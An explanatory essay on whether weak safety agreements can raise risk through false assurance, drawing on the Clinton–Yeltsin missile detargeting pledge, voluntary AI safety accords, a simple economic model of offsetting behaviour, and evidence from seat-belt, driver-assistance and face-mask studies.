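# Risk compensation and moral hazard: can a weak safety agreement increase risk?

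## What it means for an agreement to give false assurance

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. The idea is best known from road safety, where the economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers had responded to new car safety rules by driving more dangerously. A similar worry applies to agreements. Governments or companies that sign a safety pledge, and the public that hears of it, may feel safer than the pledge makes them. If they then drop precautions they would otherwise have kept, they can end up in more danger than if nobody had signed.

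If two rivals exchange a promise that neither is allowed to check, both feel relieved and become a little less careful. The closest real case is the Moscow Declaration of 14 January 1994, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting*, in which Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that from 30 May neither country would keep its strategic missiles aimed at the other. They made no provision for checking. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Bruce Blair (1997), a Brookings Institution specialist in nuclear command, told a House subcommittee that the steps they took were "entirely cosmetic and symbolic". The Russian military had set its missiles to a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime aim points in their memory, and one order over a computer network would restore them in ten seconds.

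Clinton nevertheless repeated the pledge often in his speeches. During the debate on the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican, counted 130 times that the president had told Americans that Russian missiles no longer pointed at them. Weldon argued that Congress funds the military according to the threat voters perceive, so voters who heard this often enough would ask for cuts. Waller (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, told a House subcommittee that such claims fed "a profound sense of complacency". Neither man showed that anybody had relaxed because of the pledge. There is little sign that Russia did, since Waller's own chronology for 1995 and 1996 lists many new missiles, test launches and large exercises.

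### The basic terms

False assurance is a belief that an agreement or measure protects more than it does. Clinton's words may have been true, in that Russian missiles had no American target set on an ordinary day. But a listener could easily conclude from them, wrongly, that Russia could no longer strike at short notice.

A weak agreement is a commitment with little or no verification, penalty or binding limit. A narrow agreement can still be strong, as when two states ban a single type of missile and send inspectors to each other's factories. A recent weak agreement is the understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve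 humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping the technology under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

People can respond to a measure of this kind in several ways, and the differences are easiest to see at household scale.

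Risk compensation, or offsetting behaviour, occurs when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, as when a driver with anti-lock brakes follows the car in front more closely. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, James Hedlund described the theory as holding that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. In an experiment that Clemson News described in *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, people with safety gear on a virtual roof leaned over the edge and stayed exposed for longer, and their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%. Because the experiment was a simulation, this figure doesn't show how injuries would change.

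Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a man who has hired a car with full damage cover squeezes it into a tight parking space because he won't have to pay for a scratch. He may judge the chance of a scratch accurately and still take the risk.

The lulling effect occurs when an arms control agreement leads a state or its public to become less watchful or put less effort into defence. Something similar happens when two neighbours settle a boundary feud and one of them, without doing anything rash himself, stops checking whether the other has moved the fence.

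Crowding out occurs when a mild measure reduces support for a stricter one or makes it less likely. For example, a council might put up a "slow" sign after a crash, and the petition for a speed hump then loses support. The harm is that the street never gets the hump, even though drivers may behave exactly as before or slightly better.

### Four steps from a pledge to added risk

Anyone who claims that a weak agreement has increased risk through false assurance needs to establish four things:

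1. People notice the agreement and believe in it.
2. They believe that it protects more than it does.
3. The belief changes what they do.
4. The change adds more risk than the agreement removes.

If any one of these fails, so does the claim.

A weak agreement can do harm only if somebody whose conduct matters believes it is strong. That belief is harder to create than it may seem, because anyone who looks can see that the agreement has no inspectors and no penalties. Weldon's 130 speeches are good evidence that Americans heard about detargeting, but he offered no poll of what they believed, only his impression of his constituents. The legislators who set the defence budget had reason to know that the pledge was weak. Weldon reminded them that the Defense Department had already reported that it could not verify the pledge, and Ron Dellums, the Democrat who opposed Weldon's amendment, said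 that he agreed with its substance and objected to its drafting.

The gap between belief and protection is the best documented part of the detargeting case, though people disagreed about how much protection the pledge gave. Defenders held that a missile launched by accident would no longer reach a strategic target, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* (1994) also judged that the pledge made accidental nuclear war somewhat less likely. Blair replied that a Russian missile launched by mistake would automatically switch back to its primary wartime target, but added that an American one would fall into the ocean. If that was because of the pledge, Russia did gain a little real protection.

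Clinton more clearly overstated the effect of a similar pledge with China. In June 1998, the two countries pledged not to target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that Clinton said this "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. But changing where a missile will land does not stop it from being launched by accident.

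The overestimate matters because it leads a person to run risks that he would have refused had he known his true level of protection. Someone who judges his protection correctly may still offset some of it by taking more risk, but he knows the risk he is taking and gets something in return, perhaps a faster journey. This step applies slightly differently to moral hazard, because the man with the hire car is right about his own cover. The gap is between that cover and the protection that everyone else gets.

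Many false beliefs have no effect on behaviour. A voter who thinks that no missile points at her town may have had no precautions to drop. Weldon's claim that such beliefs affect the defence budget is plausible, but he did not measure the effect. Waller said that the administration could use its claims to justify policies such as exporting supercomputers and holding back missile defence. If officials wanted those policies anyway, the assurance gave them an excuse but did not cause the policies.

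Whether a safety measure causes net harm depends on how much people change their behaviour in response. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* observed that American football players take more risks when they wear padding but still suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it. Researchers can express the size of this effect as an offset share, the fraction of a measure's predicted safety gain that is lost to changed behaviour. If engineers expect a rule to prevent 100 injuries but it prevents only 60 because people grow careless, the offset share is 0.4. If injuries rise by 20 instead, the share is 1.2, and any share above 1 means net harm.

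The weaker an agreement is, the less carelessness it takes to turn it into a net loss. If the predicted gain is two fewer injuries instead of 100, carelessness that causes three is enough to push the share to 1.5. But fewer people should believe in a weaker agreement, so it may also cause less carelessness. Much of the dispute is about which of these two tendencies is stronger in a given case.

### An ineffective agreement and a harmful one

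Critics often fail to distinguish the charge that an agreement did nothing from the charge that it made things worse. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* lists the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, alongside the 1922 Washington naval treaty and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as agreements that "either failed to deliver as promised or inadvertently made matters worse".

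A critic can support the first half of that sentence by pointing out that states renounced war and then fought one. Supporting the second half requires an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. The fact that the Second World War followed the Kellogg-Briand Pact is not evidence that the pact made the war more likely.

Suppose two rivals have ten dangerous incidents in the year before they sign a pledge and twelve in the year after. The pledge's effect depends on how many incidents there would have been in the second year without it, which nobody can observe. If there would have been fifteen, the pledge prevented three even though incidents rose, and if there would have been eight, it caused four.

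Researchers have to estimate that missing number, and each method has a weakness. Comparing the years before and after signing also captures everything else that changed. Rivals often sign when their relations have already improved, and better relations can lower both fear and defence spending without a treaty. The Soviet Union had dissolved more than two years before the Moscow Declaration, so American military budgets would have been under pressure even if Clinton and Yeltsin had said nothing about targeting. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is subject to the selection effect, a difference between the two groups that existed before anyone signed. If the more cautious companies are the ones that sign a safety pledge, the pledge may have contributed nothing to their better record afterwards.

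To assess crowding out, we need a different baseline, which is how likely a stricter measure would have been if the mild one had not come first. This matters because an agreement that is better than nothing can still be worse than the measure it displaced.

The difference also matters in practice, because cancelling an agreement that does nothing leaves the danger unchanged, while cancelling a harmful one should reduce it, provided that people notice and go back to their old precautions.

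### Six mechanisms

Besides the four reactions described above, two more appear in arguments about agreements. One is bolder conduct below a threshold. In nuclear strategy this is called the stability–instability paradox, the claim that safety from all-out war makes limited conflict more likely. The other is cover for violators. A government or company may join an agreement for its reputational benefit without intending to comply, known as window-dressing, and then continue as before under less scrutiny.

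| Mechanism | Who changes behaviour | What they believe | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | The parties to the agreement | "We are safer now" | More hazardous activity after signing, above all among those who trust the agreement most |
| Moral hazard | Whoever is shielded from the loss | "Someone else will pay" | More risk where others cover the losses, less when the cover shrinks |
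| Reduced vigilance (lulling) | The state or public that watches a rival | "They are no longer a threat" | Cuts in monitoring or defence that other causes do not explain |
| Crowding out | Voters, legislators, negotiators | "The problem is in hand" | Support for stricter measures falls once people learn of the mild one |
| Bolder conduct below a threshold | Rivals protected from the worst outcome | "This can't escalate all the way" | Fewer of the largest clashes, more of the small ones |
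| Cover for violators | Insincere members, and outsiders who ease their pressure | Members: "Joining is enough"; outsiders: "They have reformed" | Violations persist or grow after joining while criticism drops |

Evidence for one row of the table does not transfer to another. For example, a study of drivers may provide a lot of evidence about risk compensation but none about whether legislators lose interest in a problem once a pledge exists.

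### Who makes the charge, and who doubts it

Opponents of arms control have argued the longest that agreements give false assurance. In *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, called this argument, known as lulling, a standard hawkish critique, and he thought it had a history of false alarms.

Critics of voluntary self-regulation, who usually want binding rules, make a similar argument. A 2023 commentary in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, said that voluntary commitments like those AI companies had just made at the White House "tend to offer false assurance", even when "nothing changes in practice". Taken literally, this reaches only the second step of the argument, because if nothing changes in practice, the public is mistaken but no worse protected than before.

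The same gap appears in the reaction to the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. PYMNTS noted in *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* that the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes one signatory, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, as writing that it "should give people more confidence". In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that breaches have no consequences, which is a complaint that the accord is ineffective. The psychologist Gary Marcus paraphrased the signatories as agreeing "not to be regulated". That is closer to a claim that the accord crowds out regulation, which would need evidence that regulation was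 more likely before they signed.

Defenders of modest first steps disagree with both groups. The Arms Control Association reported that those who defended detargeting valued it as a demonstration of how far relations had improved since the Cold War. The companies and the White House wrote in their accord that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. On this view, a mild measure makes a stricter one more likely rather than crowding it out. Only evidence about particular cases can settle which happens.

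The camps also overlap somewhat. Trachtenberg is a critic of arms control, but in *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021) he argued that American agreements did not reduce military spending, and that presidents often sought Senate support for them by saying they required full funding for new nuclear weapons programmes. If he is right, the third step of the lulling charge is doubtful, at least for American budgets.

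## How feeling safer leads to taking more risk: a simple model

Peltzman explained offsetting behaviour as a driver's trade-off between a lower chance of dying and more "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and anything else the driver can get only by giving up some safety (quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*). A seat belt makes each increase in speed less dangerous, which gives the driver a reason to go faster.

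The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib, called this an application of the law of demand, which says that people buy more of something when its price falls. He also gave an example of driving more carefully when protection fell. He was driving at 65 to 70 miles per hour when his young daughter asked to undo her seat belt to reach a book in the back. He and his wife agreed, and he slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely.

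### A model of one person's choice

Suppose that a person decides how much of a risky activity to do, and call the amount *a*. For a driver, *a* might measure how fast and aggressively he drives. He picks the amount that makes this expression as large as possible:

*b·a* − *a*²/2 − *a·x*(1 − *ŝ*)

The first two terms are his benefit from the activity. It is worth about *b* per unit at first, and each further unit is worth a little less. The last term is the harm he expects. Without protection, each unit of activity causes an expected harm of *x*, and *ŝ* is the fraction of that harm he believes a safety measure prevents.

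A little more activity brings him *b* − *a* in benefit and *x*(1 − *ŝ*) in expected harm, per unit. He does best to stop where the two are equal:

*a* = *b* − *x*(1 − *ŝ*)

Oi, in *Safety at Any Price*, put the same rule in words in 1977: people pursue a risky activity until its marginal benefit equals its marginal accident cost. But the harm that actually follows depends on the real protection, *s*:

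actual harm = *a·x*(1 − *s*)

He chooses how much to do based on the protection he believes he has, *ŝ*, but the harm each unit causes depends on the real protection, *s*. False assurance means that *ŝ* is larger than *s*.

The table uses *b* = 10 and *x* = 4. Net benefit is what the activity is worth to him minus the actual harm.

| Measure | Real protection | Believed protection | Activity | Actual harm | Net benefit |
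|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Real and noticed | 25% | 25% | 7 | 21 | 24.5 |
| Real but unnoticed | 25% | 0% | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Empty pledge | 0% | 25% | 7 | 28 | 17.5 |

With no measure, he does 6 units and suffers a harm of 24. If he doesn't notice a measure that gives 25% protection, he still does 6 units and the harm falls to 18, as an engineer who assumed unchanged behavior would predict. If he notices it, he does 7 units and the harm is 21. The measure then reduces harm by 3 instead of the 6 the engineer predicted, so the offset share is one half.

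The empty pledge increases activity by the same amount but does not reduce danger, so harm rises to 28. The offset share is undefined here because calculating it would mean dividing by a predicted gain of zero.

Most weak agreements probably give a little protection, which puts them between the empty pledge and the real measure. If he believes a pledge gives 25% protection, he does 7 units however much it really gives. Harm then falls below the original 24 only if the real protection is more than one seventh, or about 14%. A pledge that really gives 10% would raise harm to 25.2, while one that gives 20% would lower it to 22.4, even though he still overestimates it.

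*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes an older theory by Klebelsberg in which safety declines whenever people's sense of safety grows more than their actual safety. Under the simple model in this section, that theory is too pessimistic, because a measure can still reduce harm when people moderately overrate it.

### When harm stays the same or rises

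Klebelsberg's rule can also be too optimistic. Suppose the activity is twice as dangerous, with *x* = 8. Without a measure, the person does only 2 units and harm is 16. A measure then cuts the harm per unit by 25%, from 8 to 6. He judges this protection correctly and does 4 units. Harm rises to 24, whereas the engineer predicted 12, so the offset share is 3.

This happens because his activity doubles while the danger of each unit falls by only a quarter. Harm increases whenever activity grows by a larger factor than the danger per unit shrinks. Between the two examples, at an *x* of about 5.7, the two changes cancel out and harm stays at about 24.5. A safety measure is therefore most likely to backfire when people had been avoiding most of an activity out of fear.

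The result depends on assumptions about what people want. LibreTexts gives another model in which the driver's intensity equals the quality of his safety features times his accident risk, and his satisfaction equals his intensity times his chance of avoiding an accident. His best choice is then a 50% risk, however good the features are (the authors chose unrealistically high risks to make their graphs readable). If the features become twice as good, he drives twice as intensively and is no safer.

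According to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006), a driver who gets an airbag may take all of the gain as safety, all of it as more intense driving, or some of each. He may even end up less safe than before. Researchers can't tell from economic theory which of these will happen, so they have to measure it.

### Evans's feedback parameter

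Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, proposed a way of recording such measurements in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991):

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × predicted change

The predicted change is the one engineers expect if nobody alters their behaviour, and *f* is the feedback parameter. The offset share is −*f*. When *f* is 0, the measure works as predicted, and when *f* is −1, it has no effect. In the examples above where the measure is real and noticed, *f* is −0.5 when *x* is 4 and −3 when *x* is 8.

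Evans also allowed for a positive *f*, which means that people become more careful and the measure does better than predicted. He suggested that fastening a seat belt might remind drivers that they could crash. He preferred the term "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation", partly because the second term already includes an explanation of the effect it names.

In the 1970s, Evans and Herman ran an experiment in which drivers in a stationary car chose the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters varied how quickly the stationary car accelerated. The faster setting gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. The offset share was therefore about 0.74, measured in time margin rather than crashes prevented.

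### Peltzman's trade-off and Wilde's target

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a different explanation, risk homeostasis, in which each person has a target level of risk. As Vrolix describes it, people keep comparing the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and they adjust their behaviour until the two match, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If a road feels less risky than their target, they drive less carefully.

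In the model, a person with a target harm of 24 who notices a real 25% protection would raise his activity from 6 to 8 instead of 7. Harm would return to 24, so the offset share would be 1. Peltzman's 1975 estimate was also close to full offset, but his theory allowed for a much smaller one.

Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, presumably because drivers felt in danger and took care, but accident rates returned to their old level within a year. This fits a fixed target, but it also fits Peltzman's account, because drivers who at first overestimated the danger would have been too cautious and would have relaxed as they learned the new system.

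The long-run record is much harder for Wilde to explain. Evans pointed out that the American death rate per mile was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, a gap too large to come from measuring risk by distance instead of time. He thought debating Wilde's theory made about as much sense as debating whether the earth is flat.

Evans conceded that drivers on a modern motorway might feel as safe as drivers on a country road in 1920 did, but that would be a claim about perceived risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes risk compensation, which concerns the objective chance of harm, from homeostasis, a proposed psychological mechanism for keeping perceived risk at a preferred level. So evidence that people compensate is not enough to show that they have a target. Vrolix adds that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their targets or how to measure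 them. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor list three ways people are supposed to restore their level of risk: behaving differently, switching to another mode of transport, or avoiding the risk altogether. They wrote that this scheme had received little empirical support so far.

Wilde concluded that only measures that change people's target level of risk can make them safer for long, and he recommended rewarding people for avoiding accidents. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that incentive plans at two American mines cut the days lost to accidents to about 11% and 2% of their earlier levels. Peltzman's account also predicts an improvement, because a bonus gives miners more to lose from an accident.

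Critics of weak agreements would have trouble relying on risk homeostasis, because it applies equally to strong agreements. If people offset every protection they notice, a treaty with inspections would eventually do no more good than a promise without them. The theory also implies that false assurance corrects itself, since people who trusted an empty pledge would see accidents increase and become careful again. That correction would be slow where accidents are very rare, as with accidental missile launches.

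Peltzman's account also faces objections. Economists often treat the time saved as the driver's main benefit from driving faster, but Evans found it hard to believe that a drunk driver speeds up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. He also mentioned a survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants were just driving around to keep cool. The Kuwaiti drivers are not much of a problem for Peltzman, who counted thrills as well as speed. The drunk driver is a better objection, since he probably isn't weighing anything up. But people who tend to do more of something when it feels safer will show offsetting behaviour even if they don't calculate exactly.

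### When people compensate

Hedlund identified four conditions for compensation, which Vrolix summarises as rules of thumb. If any of them is missing, people are unlikely to compensate:

- The measure is visible. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes tempt people to drive faster but shatterproof windscreens don't. Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response.
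- It affects the person, for example by making driving easier or by making him feel safer.
- He has a motive to change his behaviour, such as a wish to arrive sooner or, for competing AI developers, to release a product before a rival does.
- He has enough control over his behaviour to change it. A driver on an open road can speed up, but one under strict enforcement has much less freedom to do so.

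A weak agreement nearly always leaves its parties this freedom, because it sets no binding limits. A treaty that caps the number of missiles and has inspectors count them removes some of that freedom. The visibility condition rarely fails either, because governments usually announce their pledges. The second condition is the most likely to fail, because officials who know that a pledge is weak won't feel safer.

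The simple model also treats a measure that halves the chance of an accident the same as one that halves the injuries. Elvik, whose work Vrolix reviews, proposed that people compensate more for measures that make accidents less likely, and several studies support him. Drivers notice the effect of better brakes every day, but they notice the effect of an airbag only when they crash. Similarly, Evans argued that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the small chance of being killed. If the same is true of governments, a pledge about a remote catastrophe may change their everyday conduct less than the model implies.

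### Whether the risk-taker is better off

Taking more risk can be a sensible use of a safety measure. When *x* is 8, harm rises from 16 to 24, but the person's net benefit rises from 2 to 8 because he can now do much more of something he values. Henderson made this argument to Peltzman at the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results. He said that driving more intensely saves time, which a count of deaths and injuries leaves out. By Henderson's account, Peltzman was asking whether the law had achieved its goal, not weighing its costs and benefits.

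This defence depends on the person knowing how well protected he is. The empty pledge leads him to do an extra unit of activity that brings him 3.5 in benefit and 4 in harm, so his net benefit falls from 18 to 17.5. Oi noted some evidence that people underestimate small risks, though he considered most of it anecdotal. He also cited a survey in which workers ranked industries by danger in nearly the same order as the official injury statistics, but people could rank dangers correctly and still underestimate all of them.

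The defence also fails when other people bear the harm. A seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, and as Clemson News observed, a driver who speeds up puts them and cyclists at greater risk. Suppose each unit of driving causes pedestrians one unit of harm. When a safety measure that works and that the driver notices leads him to go from 6 units to 7, he gains 0.5 compared with staying at 6, and the pedestrians lose 1. If he considers only himself, he will still make that change. Even the Cato Institute, in an analysis that favours market-based regulation, said that safety agencies should look for cases where people are misinformed about a risk or where market decisions don't account for part of it.

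An agreement between governments can easily have both problems. If two nuclear powers relax their precautions because they overrate a pledge, they endanger their own citizens and those of neighbouring countries, most of whom had no part in the decision and gain little from it.

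## What road safety and health studies have measured

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman concluded in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that these rules had not reduced deaths.

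### National death counts

To estimate how many people would have died without the rules, Peltzman related trends in published death figures to economic and other variables. His results implied that regulation had saved some car occupants but that more pedestrians had died and non-fatal accidents had increased. Risk compensation should produce this pattern, since a seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians.

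Peltzman called the offsets "virtually complete", which corresponds to an offset share of about 1. His total included both changes in driving and the safety equipment that people would have bought without a law. If half of all buyers would have chosen seat belts anyway, a law requiring them saves only half as many lives as it seems to, even if nobody drives any faster. In a companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he claimed only that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

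Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, tested the claim about pedestrians with much more detailed records, covering 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Cars that met the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile driven. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists, where Peltzman's account predicts more. Robertson adjusted for the type and age of the vehicle, but drivers of older and newer cars may differ in ways that those adjustments miss.

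Other economists reused Peltzman's method. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, analysed data over time and found some offsetting, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

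Researchers who studied roughly the same country and period disagreed on the offset share, with estimates of about 1, well below 1, and about 0. A national series gives only one death count per year, and incomes, drinking habits, drivers' ages and road quality all change at the same time as the rules, so the estimate depends heavily on which of these the researcher includes. Peltzman's critics did not win outright, because most of the tests that Winston and colleagues reviewed in 2006 had found some offsetting. However, nearly all of those tests used totals for a country, state, county or city.

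### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that have just passed a law with the others over the same period. If deaths fall only in the states with a new law, a nationwide change such as a recession can't be the reason.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used this approach with data on belt use in every US jurisdiction. They allowed for belt use and deaths affecting each other, as when a run of bad crashes persuades people to buckle up. They found that greater belt use reduced total road deaths, but by significantly less than the federal road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant support for compensating behaviour.

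Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the analysis in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. Using data from 1983 to 1997, they first reproduced the original finding that the laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 4 to 6%. They then added 22 years of data and used a newer statistical method that works better when a law's effect varies between states or over time. The entry on the replication in FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* gives the updated figure as a 5 to 9% reduction for "primary" laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

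These percentages are much smaller than the results of crash tests. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, cite tests in which belts reduced the risk of death by 45%. They report reductions of 40 to 60% in studies that rely on crash tests or police accident reports, but only about 10% in studies of whole populations. If changed driving explained the whole gap between 45% and 10%, the offset share would be nearly 0.8.

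Risk compensation is almost certainly not the whole explanation. Maheshri and Winston also blame selection. Cautious people are more likely to wear belts and less likely to crash badly, so comparing belted and unbelted drivers overstates how much belts help. Police reports also leave out everyone who didn't crash. Researchers who have only those reports can learn how belts affect the severity of a crash, but not whether belted drivers crash more often, which is what risk compensation predicts.

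Maheshri and Winston support the lower figure by noting that belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023 while road deaths fell by only 2%. They admit that this comparison ignores everything else that changed. The comparison also exaggerates the shortfall, because most people already wore belts in 2000. Even a belt that cuts the wearer's risk by 45% would have reduced occupant deaths by only about 14% over those years, which still leaves the gap between 14% and 2% to explain.

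### Individual drivers and individual cars

In 2006, Winston and colleagues studied airbags and antilock brakes using data on individual drivers, because they thought totals across drivers might not separate the effect of a safety device from the kind of person who gets it. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have both devices. After allowing for this, the researchers found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

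That would again be an offset share of about 1, but it is inferred from a missing effect, as the researchers did not observe anyone speeding up. A study can also miss a real effect that is small compared with the noise in the data. Other researchers disagree about airbags. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, describe one earlier study in which drivers of cars with airbags drove more aggressively and put others at greater risk, and a later one that attributed this pattern to differences in who bought the cars.

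Two of the three economists who wrote the 2006 study have since found large gains from newer technology. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) studied driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and warnings when a car drifts out of its lane. They collected records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and every accident reported to the police.

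Their design relies on carmakers adding the systems to different versions of the same model in different years. For example, the most expensive version of the Acura MDX got them in the 2015 model year and the middle version in 2018, while the cheapest did not get them. This let the researchers compare nearly identical cars with and without the systems. They assumed that people did not choose the expensive version just to get the safety systems. This is plausible because that version also came with leather seats and dozens of other extras. Among drivers who later bought equipped cars, early and late buyers also had similar crash rates before their purchase.

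| Type of accident | Estimated change with driver assistance |
|---|---|
| Single-vehicle, all | 14% fewer |
| Multi-vehicle, all | 11% fewer |
| Single-vehicle, fatal | 32% fewer |
| Multi-vehicle, fatal | 1% fewer (anywhere from 22% fewer to 28% more) |

These figures already include any change in how people drove. If drivers with automatic braking texted more, the totals include the resulting accidents. Maheshri and colleagues therefore did not try to separate the behavioural response from the technical gain. Their results show that changes in driving did not cancel the benefit, but not whether they reduced it by a tenth or by half.

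The evidence is weakest in the last row of the table, on multi-vehicle fatal accidents, where the data are compatible with either a sizeable improvement or a sizeable deterioration. This matters because Peltzman worried about people outside the car, and these accidents are one of the places where harm to them would appear. The Texas records also show why national totals mislead. The researchers attribute the 19.5% rise in the state's road deaths over the period largely to people driving 20% more miles, but anyone who looked only at the total might have concluded that driver assistance had made the roads more dangerous.

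### Whether protected drivers speed

Drivers can have fewer crashes even if they speed more, so some researchers study speeding directly. Vertlib and colleagues matched all the speeding tickets that Israeli police issued in 2018 with national vehicle records. Their data covered 132,901 tickets and 2,620,123 cars of 6,318 models. They examined three systems, which warn the driver about leaving the lane, getting too close to the car in front, or approaching a pedestrian or cyclist.

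Car models with these safety systems had roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, after adjusting for the number of cars, the distance they travelled and the type of car. When the researchers added parking tickets to the analysis as a sign of how willing a model's drivers were to break rules, the overall link between safety systems and speeding disappeared. It remained only among models with many parking tickets, where safety systems were associated with even more speeding.

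If that is right, an average can hide the people who respond most. But the police and the transport ministry supplied only one year of data, by model rather than by driver, so the researchers couldn't see whether anybody sped up after getting a warning system. People who like driving fast may prefer well-equipped cars. Parking tickets are also an imperfect measure of character, because a popular model collects more tickets of every kind than a rare one, and adjusting for the number of cars may not fully correct for this.

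A study by MIT's AgeLab and Toyota followed only 24 drivers, all in New England. According to The Autopian's *Having Driver Assistance Tech In Your Car Probably Causes You To Speed*, each drove a Tesla Model 3 and a Cadillac CT5, and together they covered 38,000 miles. They sped for longer, and by slightly more, when partial automation was on than when they drove by hand. The AgeLab researchers wrote that this "may or may not be" a result of the automation.

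That caution is right, because drivers decide when to switch the system on and may do so mostly on open motorways, where people speed anyway. A car set to five miles per hour over the limit will also stay there until someone changes the setting, whereas the speed varies when a driver controls it by foot. Both could increase the speeding recorded with the system on, even if drivers feel no safer. The study had so few people and only two models of car that it is at most a reason to run a larger one, and 38,000 miles is far too short a distance to show any effect on serious crashes.

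### A randomised trial with minibuses

None of the road studies so far assigned safety measures at random. Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley (2026), in *Safer Driving for a Price*, ran a randomised trial with 203 Kenyan minibuses, in which some drivers could earn money for driving safely. They tested whether the payments made driving safer overall or only moved dangerous driving to times when nobody was monitoring.

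Speeding fell by 29% and harsh braking by 13%, with little sign that drivers took more risks at other times or in other places. This is evidence against a crude version of risk homeostasis, in which drivers who have to be careful at one time need to compensate by being reckless later. Wilde could reply that the payments had lowered the drivers' target level of risk. The improvements faded quickly, though, so any reduction in the target was brief.

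The trial has limited relevance to false assurance, because it offered the drivers a reward, not protection that might have made them feel safer. It is more relevant to agreements with partial monitoring, where critics expect the parties to move the forbidden activity to where it isn't monitored. The minibus drivers mostly did not do this, although they had much less to gain from it than a government with a secret weapons programme.

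### Face masks

Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used smartphone location data to compare how long Americans stayed at home in the two weeks before and after a mask order. They adjusted for case numbers, weather and business reopenings. They also adjusted for the time since the local stay-at-home order, because people were growing tired of staying in regardless of mask orders.

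People spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after a mask order, a fall of about 2 to 4%, and they went to restaurants more often. Most comparisons of neighbouring states with and without orders showed the same pattern, but some showed the opposite. People may also have taken a mask order as a sign that officials now considered it acceptable to go out, and so gone out more even if they didn't feel better protected.

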